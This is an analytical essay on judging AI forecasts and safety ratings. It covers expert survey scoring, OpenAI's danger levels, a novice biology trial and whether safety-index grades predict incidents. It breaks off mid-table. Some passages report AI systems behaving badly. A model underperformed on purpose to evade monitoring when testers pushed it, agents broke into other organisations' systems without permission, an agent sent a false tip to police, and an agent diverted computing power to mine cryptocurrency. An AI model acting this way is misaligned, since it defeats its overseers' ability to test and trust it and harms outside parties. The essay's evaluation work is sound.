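The example assumes that forecasters report the share they think most likely. The institute says it scores single-number estimates by squared error, which rewards forecasters for reporting the average of the shares they consider possible. If the first forecaster thought the alternative was a 50% vote for slow, the best answer would be 0.51 × 30% + 0.49 × 50%, or about 40%. Bouchard's conclusion still holds, because forecasters with very different beliefs can report the same average.

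Suppose Dev is certain that progress will be patchy, and that 23% of the panel will choose rapid while most of the others choose moderate. Ella thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses rapid, and she expects nobody to choose it otherwise. Both should answer 23%, although Dev thinks rapid can't win the vote and Ella gives it a 23% chance of winning.

The share equals the probability in Ella's case because she expects the panel to vote unanimously and correctly. More generally,

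expected share = p × (share if progress is rapid) + (1 - p) × (share if it isn't)

where p is the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster might give rapid progress a 10% chance, expect 95% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and expect 15% to choose rapid even if it doesn't. The right answer is then 0.095 + 0.135 = 23%, more than double the forecaster's probability.

Connacher Murphy, the paper's first author, replied to Bouchard in a personal capacity, not on behalf of the institute. Murphy defended presenting the results as probabilities, as long as the paper added that they referred to the best match. Murphy argued that letting the panel's later judgement settle the question makes it possible to reward accurate forecasts, and that research on the wisdom of crowds supports this approach. That is a good reason to hold a vote, but not to ask for vote shares, because the institute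 could have rewarded experts just as well for the probability they gave to each scenario winning the most votes.

By early December 2025, the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Bouchard credits another critic, the blogger titotal, with persuading the institute.

The new wording describes the question correctly, but it can't show how the experts understood it. Murphy and colleagues wrote that respondents "assign probabilities that sum to 100%" on this question. They also had to drop another question, about AI in schools, because forecasters read it in opposing ways. If some experts gave probabilities and others gave vote shares, the 23% is an average of two different quantities.

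### How slow is "slow"?

Bouchard's first complaint was that even the slowest scenario assumes a lot of progress. It includes household robots and AI that can do half of all day-long freelance software jobs, which Bouchard considers human-level AI or close to it. Someone who expects AI to stagnate has no scenario to choose. Bouchard also suspects that calling so much progress "slow" makes respondents expect more of it. For comparison, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032.

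Murphy replied that "best matching" covers outcomes beyond either end of the scale, so stagnation would count as slow, and that adding more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse. Murphy also noted that some people held the opposite view to Bouchard's, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025.

Murphy is right that the vote can still work without a stagnation scenario. But the results lose information, because the 28% for the slow scenario doesn't show how many votes the experts expected from people who had seen almost no progress. In the institute's own summary, Murphy and colleagues add to the confusion by writing that progress in the slow scenario would "plateau at close-to-current levels", which doesn't fit a description that includes robots loading dishwashers.

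One version of the survey can't show whether the scenarios swayed the answers. Bouchard points to an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. Murphy attributes that gap to the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities, which seems fair, since few people would consider 23% or 28% very small. The institute is running experiments on wording within the panel, and it would be good to include a version with a true stagnation scenario.

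### What a score in 2030 would show

The simplest way to score a forecast of the vote is to add up the squared differences between the forecast and actual shares. The table shows the score that the average expert's forecast of 28%, 49% and 23% would get in two invented votes. The last column shows the Brier score the same numbers would get if readers mistook them for each scenario's probability of winning the most votes.

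| Votes for slow, moderate and rapid | Squared error as vote shares | Brier score as probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, 40%, 45% | 0.073 | 0.91 |
| 15%, 43%, 42% | 0.057 | 0.39 |

The two votes differ only in the choices of about ten of the 339 experts. The error in the vote shares hardly changes, but the Brier score more than halves because the winner changes from rapid to moderate. Forecasts of vote shares therefore have an advantage when the vote is close, since a few undecided panelists can't change the score much. The ranked probability score could also compare the two sets of shares, and would penalise a forecaster less for votes that went to a neighbouring scenario.

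A small error doesn't necessarily show skill. Someone who guessed a third for each scenario would have an error of 0.052 in the first vote, lower than the average expert's. The question also has only one outcome, so it can't show whether anyone who answered it is well calibrated.

Even a consistently good score would mainly show that a forecaster understood the panel. A forecaster who thought AI had stalled, but believed that other experts were easily impressed, could score well by predicting many votes for "rapid". Murphy and colleagues classify the outcome as "ground truth", their term for a result that comes from data or independent research. That is reasonable for the vote count, which anyone can check, but the votes are still only opinions about AI.

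The result could also depend on who votes. The institute told respondents that the panel was 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% people from industry and 35% people from policy, but it gives the four groups equal weight when it reports their forecasts. It promises to recruit a panel with the original mix if the membership changes significantly. The mix may not matter much, since Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the groups' forecasts.

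A potentially bigger problem is that many of the voters will also have made forecasts. An expert who predicted in 2025 that "rapid" would get a large vote has a reason to vote for it in 2030. The institute plans to use a scoring method that rewards honest votes, although it hadn't chosen one when it published the first results.

### The questions in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth survey, from April and May 2026, which was the first to repeat a question from the original survey. The question asks how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. The average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The institute had said in 2025 that it would never resolve this question because it is inherently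 subjective, so nobody will be able to say whether the experts' answers became more accurate.

The survey also asked when "rapid AI progress" would arrive, but the institute's summary doesn't give the answers. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a very wide range of work at least as well as people, the survey asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that it exists. This is a clear improvement on the vote-share question. Experts still decide the outcome, but each forecast is now the probability of a yes-or-no event, so the Brier score can be used to score it.

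The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it does happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039 and expected it by 2050. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, a forecast people could check long before the end of the century.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used very similar scenario descriptions but asked respondents directly for the probability of each scenario. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance. The original panel expected those two scenarios to receive 72% of votes, but the respondents were also different, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the question.

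The judgement in 2030 could affect many forecasts besides the one about the vote. Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen to the economy in each scenario. If progress is rapid, economists expect the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year and the share of adults in the labour force to fall to 55% by 2050. These forecasts apply only if progress is rapid. If experts split 45% to 40% between rapid and moderate, it would be unclear which set of economic forecasts to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later survey that also made forecasts, in this case of catastrophes, conditional on progress scenarios.

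### Uneven progress and fixed levels

A close vote is quite likely even if the experts agree about every fact. Suppose by 2030 AI matches the rapid scenario in software and writing, the moderate one in research, and the slow one in cars and home robots. An expert who cares most about office work might choose rapid, while one who cares most about physical work might choose slow. A third might average the five areas and choose moderate, although that scenario fits only research. The vote would then mostly reflect how experts weigh different abilities.

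Fixed performance levels are meant to avoid this by comparing AI with people. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines five levels above "no AI". An "emerging" system performs as well as or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "expert" means at least the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" means at least the 99th, and "superhuman" means better than everyone.

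Morris and colleagues rate narrow and general ability separately, so a chess program can be rated superhuman at chess while a chatbot is rated only "emerging" as a general system, which is where they placed ChatGPT in 2023. This describes uneven abilities much better than a single story about the whole world does, and outsiders can test whether a system reaches a given percentile on a single task.

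The general rating has the same difficulty, because it depends on how many tasks AI must do well and which tasks are on the list. Suppose "competent" means matching the median skilled adult on more than half the tasks. AI that does so on six tasks out of ten qualifies. If someone adds three tasks that it can't do, it succeeds on only six out of 13 and no longer qualifies, although its abilities haven't changed. The OECD's levels have a similar weakness, since its two rules for reaching a level can give different results for the same model.

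The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is more exact about breadth. AI must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. This leaves less room for argument, but falling short in a single occupation would be enough to keep AI from counting as AGI. It could overtake lawyers, accountants and programmers and still not qualify because it was worse than good therapists. Nobody is likely to test every occupation, so the panel would still have to use its judgement.

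A forecast about a single benchmark is easier to judge. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take human experts. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected the best AI system at the end of the year to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months left in the year, that was already strong evidence that the forecast was too low. But the benchmark covers only software tasks, which are a small part of what people mean by AI progress.

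### Grading a story after the fact

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, is a detailed story about how AI could become superhuman within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the early part of the story with what had happened. They estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the story's pace, and a later preliminary estimate was about 75%.

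A pace is more informative than a verdict of "right" or "wrong". At a constant 65% of the story's pace, a milestone that the story placed 24 months after publication would take about 37 months, and at 75% it would take 32. But a constant pace is doubtful here because AI increasingly speeds up AI research in the story, so an early delay would also delay the later acceleration.

The pace also depends on how the graders calculate it. For example, a story might have AI's score on a test rise from 40% to 80% in eight months, with most of the improvement at the end, so that it reaches 66% after seven months. If real AI scores 66% after eight months, it has made 65% of the predicted gain. But it is only one month behind, so it has moved through the story at 88% of the predicted pace. Both calculations are reasonable, and their results differ by more than Lifland and Kokotajlo's two estimates do.

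An average over many predictions can hide uneven progress, as the panel's vote can. The overall pace could be the same whether AI is on schedule in software and far behind in other work, or slightly behind in everything. The events in a story also depend on one another, so a single mistake could make 20 predictions fail. The predictions for 2025 were the least dramatic part of *AI 2027*, so even a perfect score on them would be only modest evidence about the more surprising later events.

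Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write the story they graded. They know best what they meant by it, and their result of 65% is unflattering, since it means progress was slower than they expected. But hindsight can bias how graders decide which statements count as predictions, how to read the vague ones and how much weight to give each. Outsiders could grade the same text without seeing the authors' verdicts, as outside experts did for the Canadian intelligence forecasts. If the outsiders' estimates of the pace ranged from 50% to 90%, a rise from 65% to 75% in the authors' figure would mean very little.

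## Do developers' own danger levels match what their models turn out to do?

AI developers rate the danger of their own models, much as Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own story. The developers' safety frameworks contain danger levels, categories that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI has announced several such levels since 2025, usually with its reasons, so outsiders can compare the levels with later evidence.

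### How a model gets its level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each field has two levels, High and Critical. The table paraphrases the definitions for the first two fields.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process for a biological threat without people |
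| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

A "novice" is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical.

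OpenAI's staff first run automated tests with score limits they chose in advance. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study by outside experts. The framework calls for "holistic judgment", so a score above the limit doesn't automatically mean that the model has crossed the threshold. The group then recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

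A danger level therefore combines a measurement, an opinion and a decision, and has no probability attached. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the framework for barely describing the tests. Readers have to look for those descriptions in system cards, the reports that OpenAI publishes with its models.

OpenAI's original 2023 framework used a longer scale that started at "Low". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another LessWrong post, describes the removal of the Low and Medium levels as a loss, because they made models easier to compare. Their removal also makes the ratings harder to test, since a harmless model and one just short of High now share a category and nobody can check whether OpenAI could tell them apart.

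Anthropic set similar thresholds in the framework it used in 2025. A model reached the lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, and the higher one if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Neither company's wording includes a number. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 2% to 3%, one expert could call that meaningful and another trivial, even if they agreed on everything the model can do.

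### "Meets" and "cannot rule out"

A developer that says a model meets a threshold is claiming that the model has the capability. Developers apply the same safeguards as a precaution when they say they cannot rule the capability out, so the two statements are easy to confuse.

| Date | Model | Field | Level | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology | High | A precaution, without "definitive evidence" |
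| August 2025 | GPT-5, reasoning version | Biology | High | Treated as High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | High | Treated as High |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Both | High | Treated as High |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical | "Cannot rule out" |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical | "Meets" the threshold |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Biology | High | A precaution |
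| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Cybersecurity | Critical | Rated Critical |

OpenAI compared its treatment of GPT-5 with that of ChatGPT agent, and a year later it was still "treating" GPT-5.6 Sol as High. The company moved from doubt to a definite claim about the same model only for Astra's cyber abilities, which took 25 days. OpenAI doesn't appear to have lowered any model's level. The change from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber to Critical for GPT-6 Cyber was not a revision, because these are different models.

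Press reports didn't always distinguish a precautionary High rating from a demonstrated High capability. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) explained that OpenAI was treating ChatGPT agent as High because it could potentially help a novice. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* said the company had "officially classified" it as "a high bio-risk tool". Proof that ChatGPT agent gave novices no help would contradict the IBTimes UK account, but OpenAI never claimed to have shown that the model helped them.

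### The biology precaution and the novice trial

OpenAI's evidence on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 was mixed. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the model did no better than its predecessors on one test of laboratory troubleshooting. On two others it fell short of the expert scores of 54% and 80%, which OpenAI was using as its limits for High by September 2026. But SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that ChatGPT Agent answered four out of ten very hard questions, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model.

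Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that would not refuse their requests. They thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but that a beginner would still need practical skills and the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. OpenAI explained that its earlier models had already been close to High, and that small improvements could together push a model over the threshold. This is a good reason for precaution, since a company that compared each model only with the last might never notice that it had crossed the threshold. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for not waiting for definitive evidence.

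The best check on this decision is a trial that was already under way. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet without AI (76 people). Participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The main outcome was whether they completed a core sequence of three tasks that stood in for making a virus.

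Four people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI either lowering or raising success substantially. Because so few people finished the sequence, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing it.

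Other results suggest that AI helped a little. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. When the researchers later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the planned one.

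The trial also tested forecasts by specialists and superforecasters, who had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. The forecast for the AI group was clearly much too high, since a true rate of 27% would produce four or fewer successes among 77 people only about once in a million trials. For the group without AI, a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9% of the time. But the predicted ratio between the groups, 2.25, is still inside the trial's interval, so the experts may mainly have underestimated how hard the work was with or without AI.

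There are several reasons why the trial can't show whether OpenAI's designation was right:

- **The threshold has no number.** If "meaningful" help means doubling a novice's chance of success, the trial didn't rule it out. If it means a tenfold increase, the trial makes it very unlikely for these tasks.
- **The participants were not quite OpenAI's novices.** Half came from biological fields, but 18% came from the humanities or other non-technical subjects. They also couldn't study outside the sessions, whereas OpenAI's experts worried most about a resourceful novice who persists.
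- **The models were different.** Hong and colleagues don't list ChatGPT agent among them. Participants could use GPT-5, but only for about the last two weeks.
- **The tasks left things out.** Nobody had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a complete project. AI might help more with these than with the tasks in the trial, or less.

The trial is more relevant to Anthropic's precaution. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's lower threshold. The trial's AI group had access to Opus 4 throughout. Even so, the result does not rule out a benefit that some people would call significant.

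Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, so the results can't show that OpenAI ignored evidence in July 2025. They are also now a poor guide to newer models. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI still described its High designation in biology as a precaution and wrote that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion. Nearly 14 months after first making the designation, OpenAI had neither confirmed nor withdrawn it.

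### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI placed ChatGPT agent below High in cybersecurity in July 2025. It first treated a model as High in February 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), which also announces that Astra meets the Critical threshold. The company therefore went from High to Critical in about seven months.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, is weak evidence of its ability because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled another and used that instead. OpenAI then built a test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

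The strongest evidence came from a test in which OpenAI's own experts gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system, without hints. According to OpenAI, Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and into the official version after another 12. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours. But the threshold requires success against "many" well-defended critical systems, and two successes fall short of that. OpenAI responsibly withheld the products' names until their makers could fix the flaws, but this means outsiders can't check the result.

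Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra discovered previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Irregular's failures show only that Astra didn't succeed under Irregular's test conditions. OpenAI's experts let Astra work for many hours with up to 64 helper agents, and if their two successes were genuine, Irregular's failures don't disprove them. Whether OpenAI set the level too high then depends on how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be, which the framework doesn't specify.

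Some later evidence supports the rating. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a related model, to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, which makes the browser, classified as high severity. OpenAI also claimed to have working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Mozilla's classification is valuable because it comes from outside OpenAI. But GPT-6 Cyber is not Astra. Researchers were also using the model, while the threshold's wording about unknown flaws requires a model to work without human help.

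### Did the level come before independent evidence?

OpenAI first raised the possibility of a Critical level on the basis of internal tests and expert assessments. When OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, testing by government agencies and safety organisations was still planned. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called the evidence preliminary. The 1 September announcement cited benchmarks and expert assessments. Irregular's figures appeared in the system card two days later, so the public saw the level before the figures, though OpenAI may have seen them before it decided.

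Setting the danger level before outside testing is the right order for a precaution, since waiting for the results would leave a dangerous model with weak safeguards. It also lets the outside test check the developer's judgment, because a level set afterwards may only repeat the test's result.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models from several developers. It measures how often they complete cyber tasks of different difficulty and how far they get in attacks on simulated networks. Broadly, models have improved rapidly in its evaluations, which fits OpenAI's move to a higher level. But the institute doesn't assign OpenAI's levels, and success on a simulated network can't show that a model would defeat many well-defended real systems. Unless someone says beforehand which of the institute's results should correspond to High and which to Critical, almost any rise in its scores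 could seem to confirm OpenAI's rating.

### How many unnecessary precautions are too many?

Under the cost-based warning rule, a developer that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should act at any probability above 10%. If it gives three models 12%, 40% and 95% chances of having a dangerous capability, it should put all three at the higher level and expect about one and a half of those decisions, on average, to be unnecessary.

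A large share of false alarms therefore doesn't by itself show that a developer is too cautious. A share well above 90% over many independent cases would show it, because the average probability must then have been below 10%. A developer with no false alarms has probably been waiting for too much proof.

In the novice trial, for example, the pooled estimate implies roughly a one-in-eight chance that AI at least doubled success on a typical task. If a doubling counts as meaningful, a developer with these costs should have kept the precaution even after seeing the results, though the decision would have been close.

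Assigning a model a higher danger level than it warrants can waste computing power and hold up useful work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and warned that its safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including cyberdefense. The cost of failing to assign a level that was needed is much harder to estimate. If that failure added a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $200 billion disaster, its expected cost would be $200 million. If assigning the level unnecessarily cost $20 million, it would then be worth assigning once the probability that it was needed exceeded about 9%. If doing so cost $200 million, the threshold would be 50%. OpenAI's framework doesn't give such figures, so outsiders can't tell what probability it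 takes to trigger a precaution.

Successive precautions are also far from independent. If ChatGPT agent was well below High in biology, GPT-5 probably was too a few weeks later. How early the developer acted may be a more useful measure. Suppose a developer expects its models to cross a threshold at some point in the next 20 months, with every month equally likely, and considers a month without necessary safeguards 20 times as bad as a month with unnecessary ones. It should act after about one month, when the chance that a model has already crossed the threshold reaches 1 in 21. On average, the safeguards would start about nine months too early. On these assumptions, OpenAI's 14 months of precaution in biology would be unremarkable.

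### Why safeguards hide the outcome

Waiting to see whether anyone uses a model to cause harm hardly tests its danger level if the model has safeguards. Suppose five people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1% chance of success without AI. Help from a model that has reached High would raise this to 3%, but its safeguards block nine in ten attempts to get that help. The chance of a year without a successful attack is then 94%, compared with 95% if the model couldn't help at all. Because these chances are so close, a year without a successful attack provides almost no evidence about the level. Even without safeguards, the chance of such a year would be 86%.

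Safeguards can also distort the tests developers use to set danger levels. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests, and a model that refuses a test question gets no credit even if it knows the answer. Astra scored 63% on a 60-question biology test, below the limit of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as successes, the score rose to 90%.

Astra answered 38 questions correctly and withheld a full answer to 16, and the limit is 48. It would have reached the limit by answering ten of those 16 correctly. That seems likely, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, but the questions it refused may have been harder. Counting every refusal as a success gives an upper bound, which is reasonable as a precaution but can't establish that Astra has the capability. Astra exceeded the limit on three of the four tests for High in biology, but OpenAI thinks two of those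 three may have become too easy to be informative.

In a better test, independent researchers would get a version of the model without safeguards, in a secure setting, and measure its abilities on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task. OpenAI partly did this when it gave SecureBio a version of Astra that doesn't refuse. A laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues could test the rest of the claim, about what people can do with the model's help.

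### Testing the models below the threshold

Checking only the models that developers call dangerous would reveal false alarms but no misses. Suppose a developer rates 50 models and places ten at High. Outsiders test those ten and confirm that eight have a dangerous capability, so the developer seems to be right 80% of the time. If four of the other 40 models also had the capability, the developer identified only eight of the 12 dangerous models, but nobody would notice the four misses because outsiders tested only the ten rated High.

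Under OpenAI's procedure, a model could easily turn out to be more capable than its assigned level suggests. If the model stays under the limits on automated tests, OpenAI's advisory group may conclude that it is below the threshold without deeper study. The framework treats one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because users may later find better tools and methods to get more out of it. A model correctly rated below High at release could therefore reach High a year later without being changed.

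A low score can also be deliberate. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors detecting it. This doesn't mean that Astra does so unprompted, but it makes its low scores less reassuring.

It would be a mistake to test only the models that a developer has already called Critical. Models below a threshold normally have fewer safeguards hiding their abilities, which helps with testing. No OpenAI model had a Critical rating in July 2026, when the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The break-in doesn't prove that OpenAI had missed a Critical capability, since the company's definition of High already includes attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

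## Have better-graded developers had fewer safety failures?

OpenAI had the second-highest score on the AI Safety Index when its agents broke into Hugging Face. One case can't show whether better-graded developers have fewer safety failures, and nobody appears to have published a study comparing the grades with later incidents. Public records allow a rough comparison, but eight or nine developers are too few for it to be more than an illustration.

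### Incidents after the December 2025 grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a staff-compiled record of serious incidents at all nine companies up to 3 June 2026. The previous grades came out on 2 December 2025 and, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Safety*, used evidence up to 8 November. The record therefore covers about six months of events after those grades were published. The table gives one incident for each of the eight companies graded in December, with each company's December score.

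| Developer | Score, December 2025 | Incident | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | Alleged use of Claude in choosing targets before a strike on an Iranian school | 28 February 2026 | March 2026 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | Mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, by a ChatGPT user | 2026 | 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | Suicide of a man whose father blames Google's Gemini chatbot | October 2025 | March 2026 |
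| xAI | 1.17 | Mass generation of sexual images with Grok, some of children | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | Collection of user data without permission | 2025 | 2025 |
| Meta | 1.10 | Alleged approval of romantic chatbots for minors | No date | January 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | Database with over a million records left open | 2025 | 2025 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | Agent in training diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency | No date | December 2025 |

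Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each had an incident after the grades came out. Pairing each of them with each of the other five developers gives 15 pairs. The developer with the incident had the lower score in only one pair, xAI and Google DeepMind, so the AUC is 1/15, or 0.07. The developers with incidents therefore tended to have better grades, but a result at least this far from 0.5 would occur by chance about 7% of the time if grades were unrelated to incidents.

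The result also depends heavily on which incidents count.

| Rule | Developers with an incident | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| It happened after the grades | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | 0.07 |
| The same, without the unconfirmed Anthropic case | OpenAI, xAI | 0.25 |
| The same as the first, but OpenAI's failure dates from its decision not to call the police | Anthropic, xAI | 0.17 |
| It became public after the grades | All except Z.ai and DeepSeek | 0.25 |
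| The developer's own product directly produced the harmful material | xAI | 0.43 |

Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that the US military used Claude to choose the target, and the military was still investigating when the institute compiled its record. In the OpenAI case, 12 employees reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations and recommended warning the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account eight months before the shooting but did not warn the police. If that decision was the safety failure, it happened in 2025, before the grades were given.

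A wrong date can change the result just as much. The institute's record dates cyberattacks on DeepSeek to January 2026 but cites a Reuters article from January 2025. Accepting the 2026 date and counting the attacks as a serious incident would add DeepSeek to the first row and raise the AUC from 0.07 to 0.25.

A yes-or-no count also treats all of these incidents as equally serious and equally the developer's fault. According to researchers the institute cites, Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI ran Grok and was slow to stop it from producing them. Other people carried out the shooting and the missile strike, and it is much less clear to what extent better AI safety practices would have prevented them.

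Starting from older grades would lengthen the follow-up period without adding much information. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) has the same top four companies in the same order, so using its grades would mostly repeat the same test.

### The agent incidents of 2026

A different kind of failure became prominent after the July 2026 grades. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* reports that the break-in at Hugging Face led to disclosures of similar incidents at Anthropic and Google, and that most such incidents became public only weeks or months after someone first reported them.

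| Developer | What its agents did | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Breached three organisations during misconfigured tests | From April | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Sent Wikimedia sites millions of requests, which may have contributed to an outage | May | October |
| OpenAI | Opened non-public files on an Australian health statistics site | By early July | September |
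| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July |
| Anthropic | Sent a false tip to a website about unsolved murders | July | 7 October |

The dates in the first row come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and those for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The other rows rely mainly on *Profitable Panic*, a newsletter article that is sceptical of the alarm about these cases. It says OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian government, and the case was public by the end of September, so the incident must have happened by early July.

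The reviewers based the July grades on evidence available up to 3 June. At least some of Anthropic's breaches and the Wikimedia traffic may have happened before then, but nobody had disclosed them, so the reviewers couldn't have used them. A comparison based on disclosure dates would count both as failures after the grade. They are better evidence of whether a panel that reads public documents can recognise a developer that already has undisclosed problems.

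Companies sometimes disclose a failure late because they were slow to notice it. *Profitable Panic* reports sharp criticism of how long Anthropic took to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, at least eight weeks after its model sent it, and told the police nine days later. Most of the delay came from failing to notice the tip, which may be more worrying than keeping quiet about it, because Anthropic is supposed to be monitoring its agents.

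Disclosure delays also shorten the useful follow-up period. If companies typically take two or three months to disclose an incident, a count made in December 2026, five months after the July grades, will miss many incidents from October onwards and be fairly complete for only the first two or three months. The count would also unfairly favour any company that discloses more slowly than the others.

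### Why a raw count can't rank developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three best grades, and all three have disclosed agent incidents. But these cases come from company disclosures and news coverage that focused on the leading developers, so they don't show that the other six had no such incidents. Showing that would take an equally thorough search at every company, including those that publish little in English.

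Even a complete list of incidents would partly measure how capable each developer's models are. A model has to be good at finding security flaws before it can break into a well-run company, so a careless developer with a weak model may never have this kind of incident. The Future of Life Institute notes that when it selected companies for the July edition, DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable. A fair comparison would match developers whose models are about equally capable, but that might leave only three or four companies.

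Testing can raise both a developer's grade and its number of incidents. Anthropic's breaches and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during model tests. A developer that never asks its agents to attack a practice target can't have an incident during such a test. The index gives credit for these tests, and in July it gave xAI a D- for Risk Assessment and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

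Dividing the number of incidents by exposure would deal with some of these problems if everyone agreed on which measure of exposure to use. The table shows three invented developers.

| Grade | Disclosed incidents | Hours worked by agents | Incidents per million hours | Hours with open internet access | Incidents per million such hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 60 million | 0.2 | 2 million | 6 |
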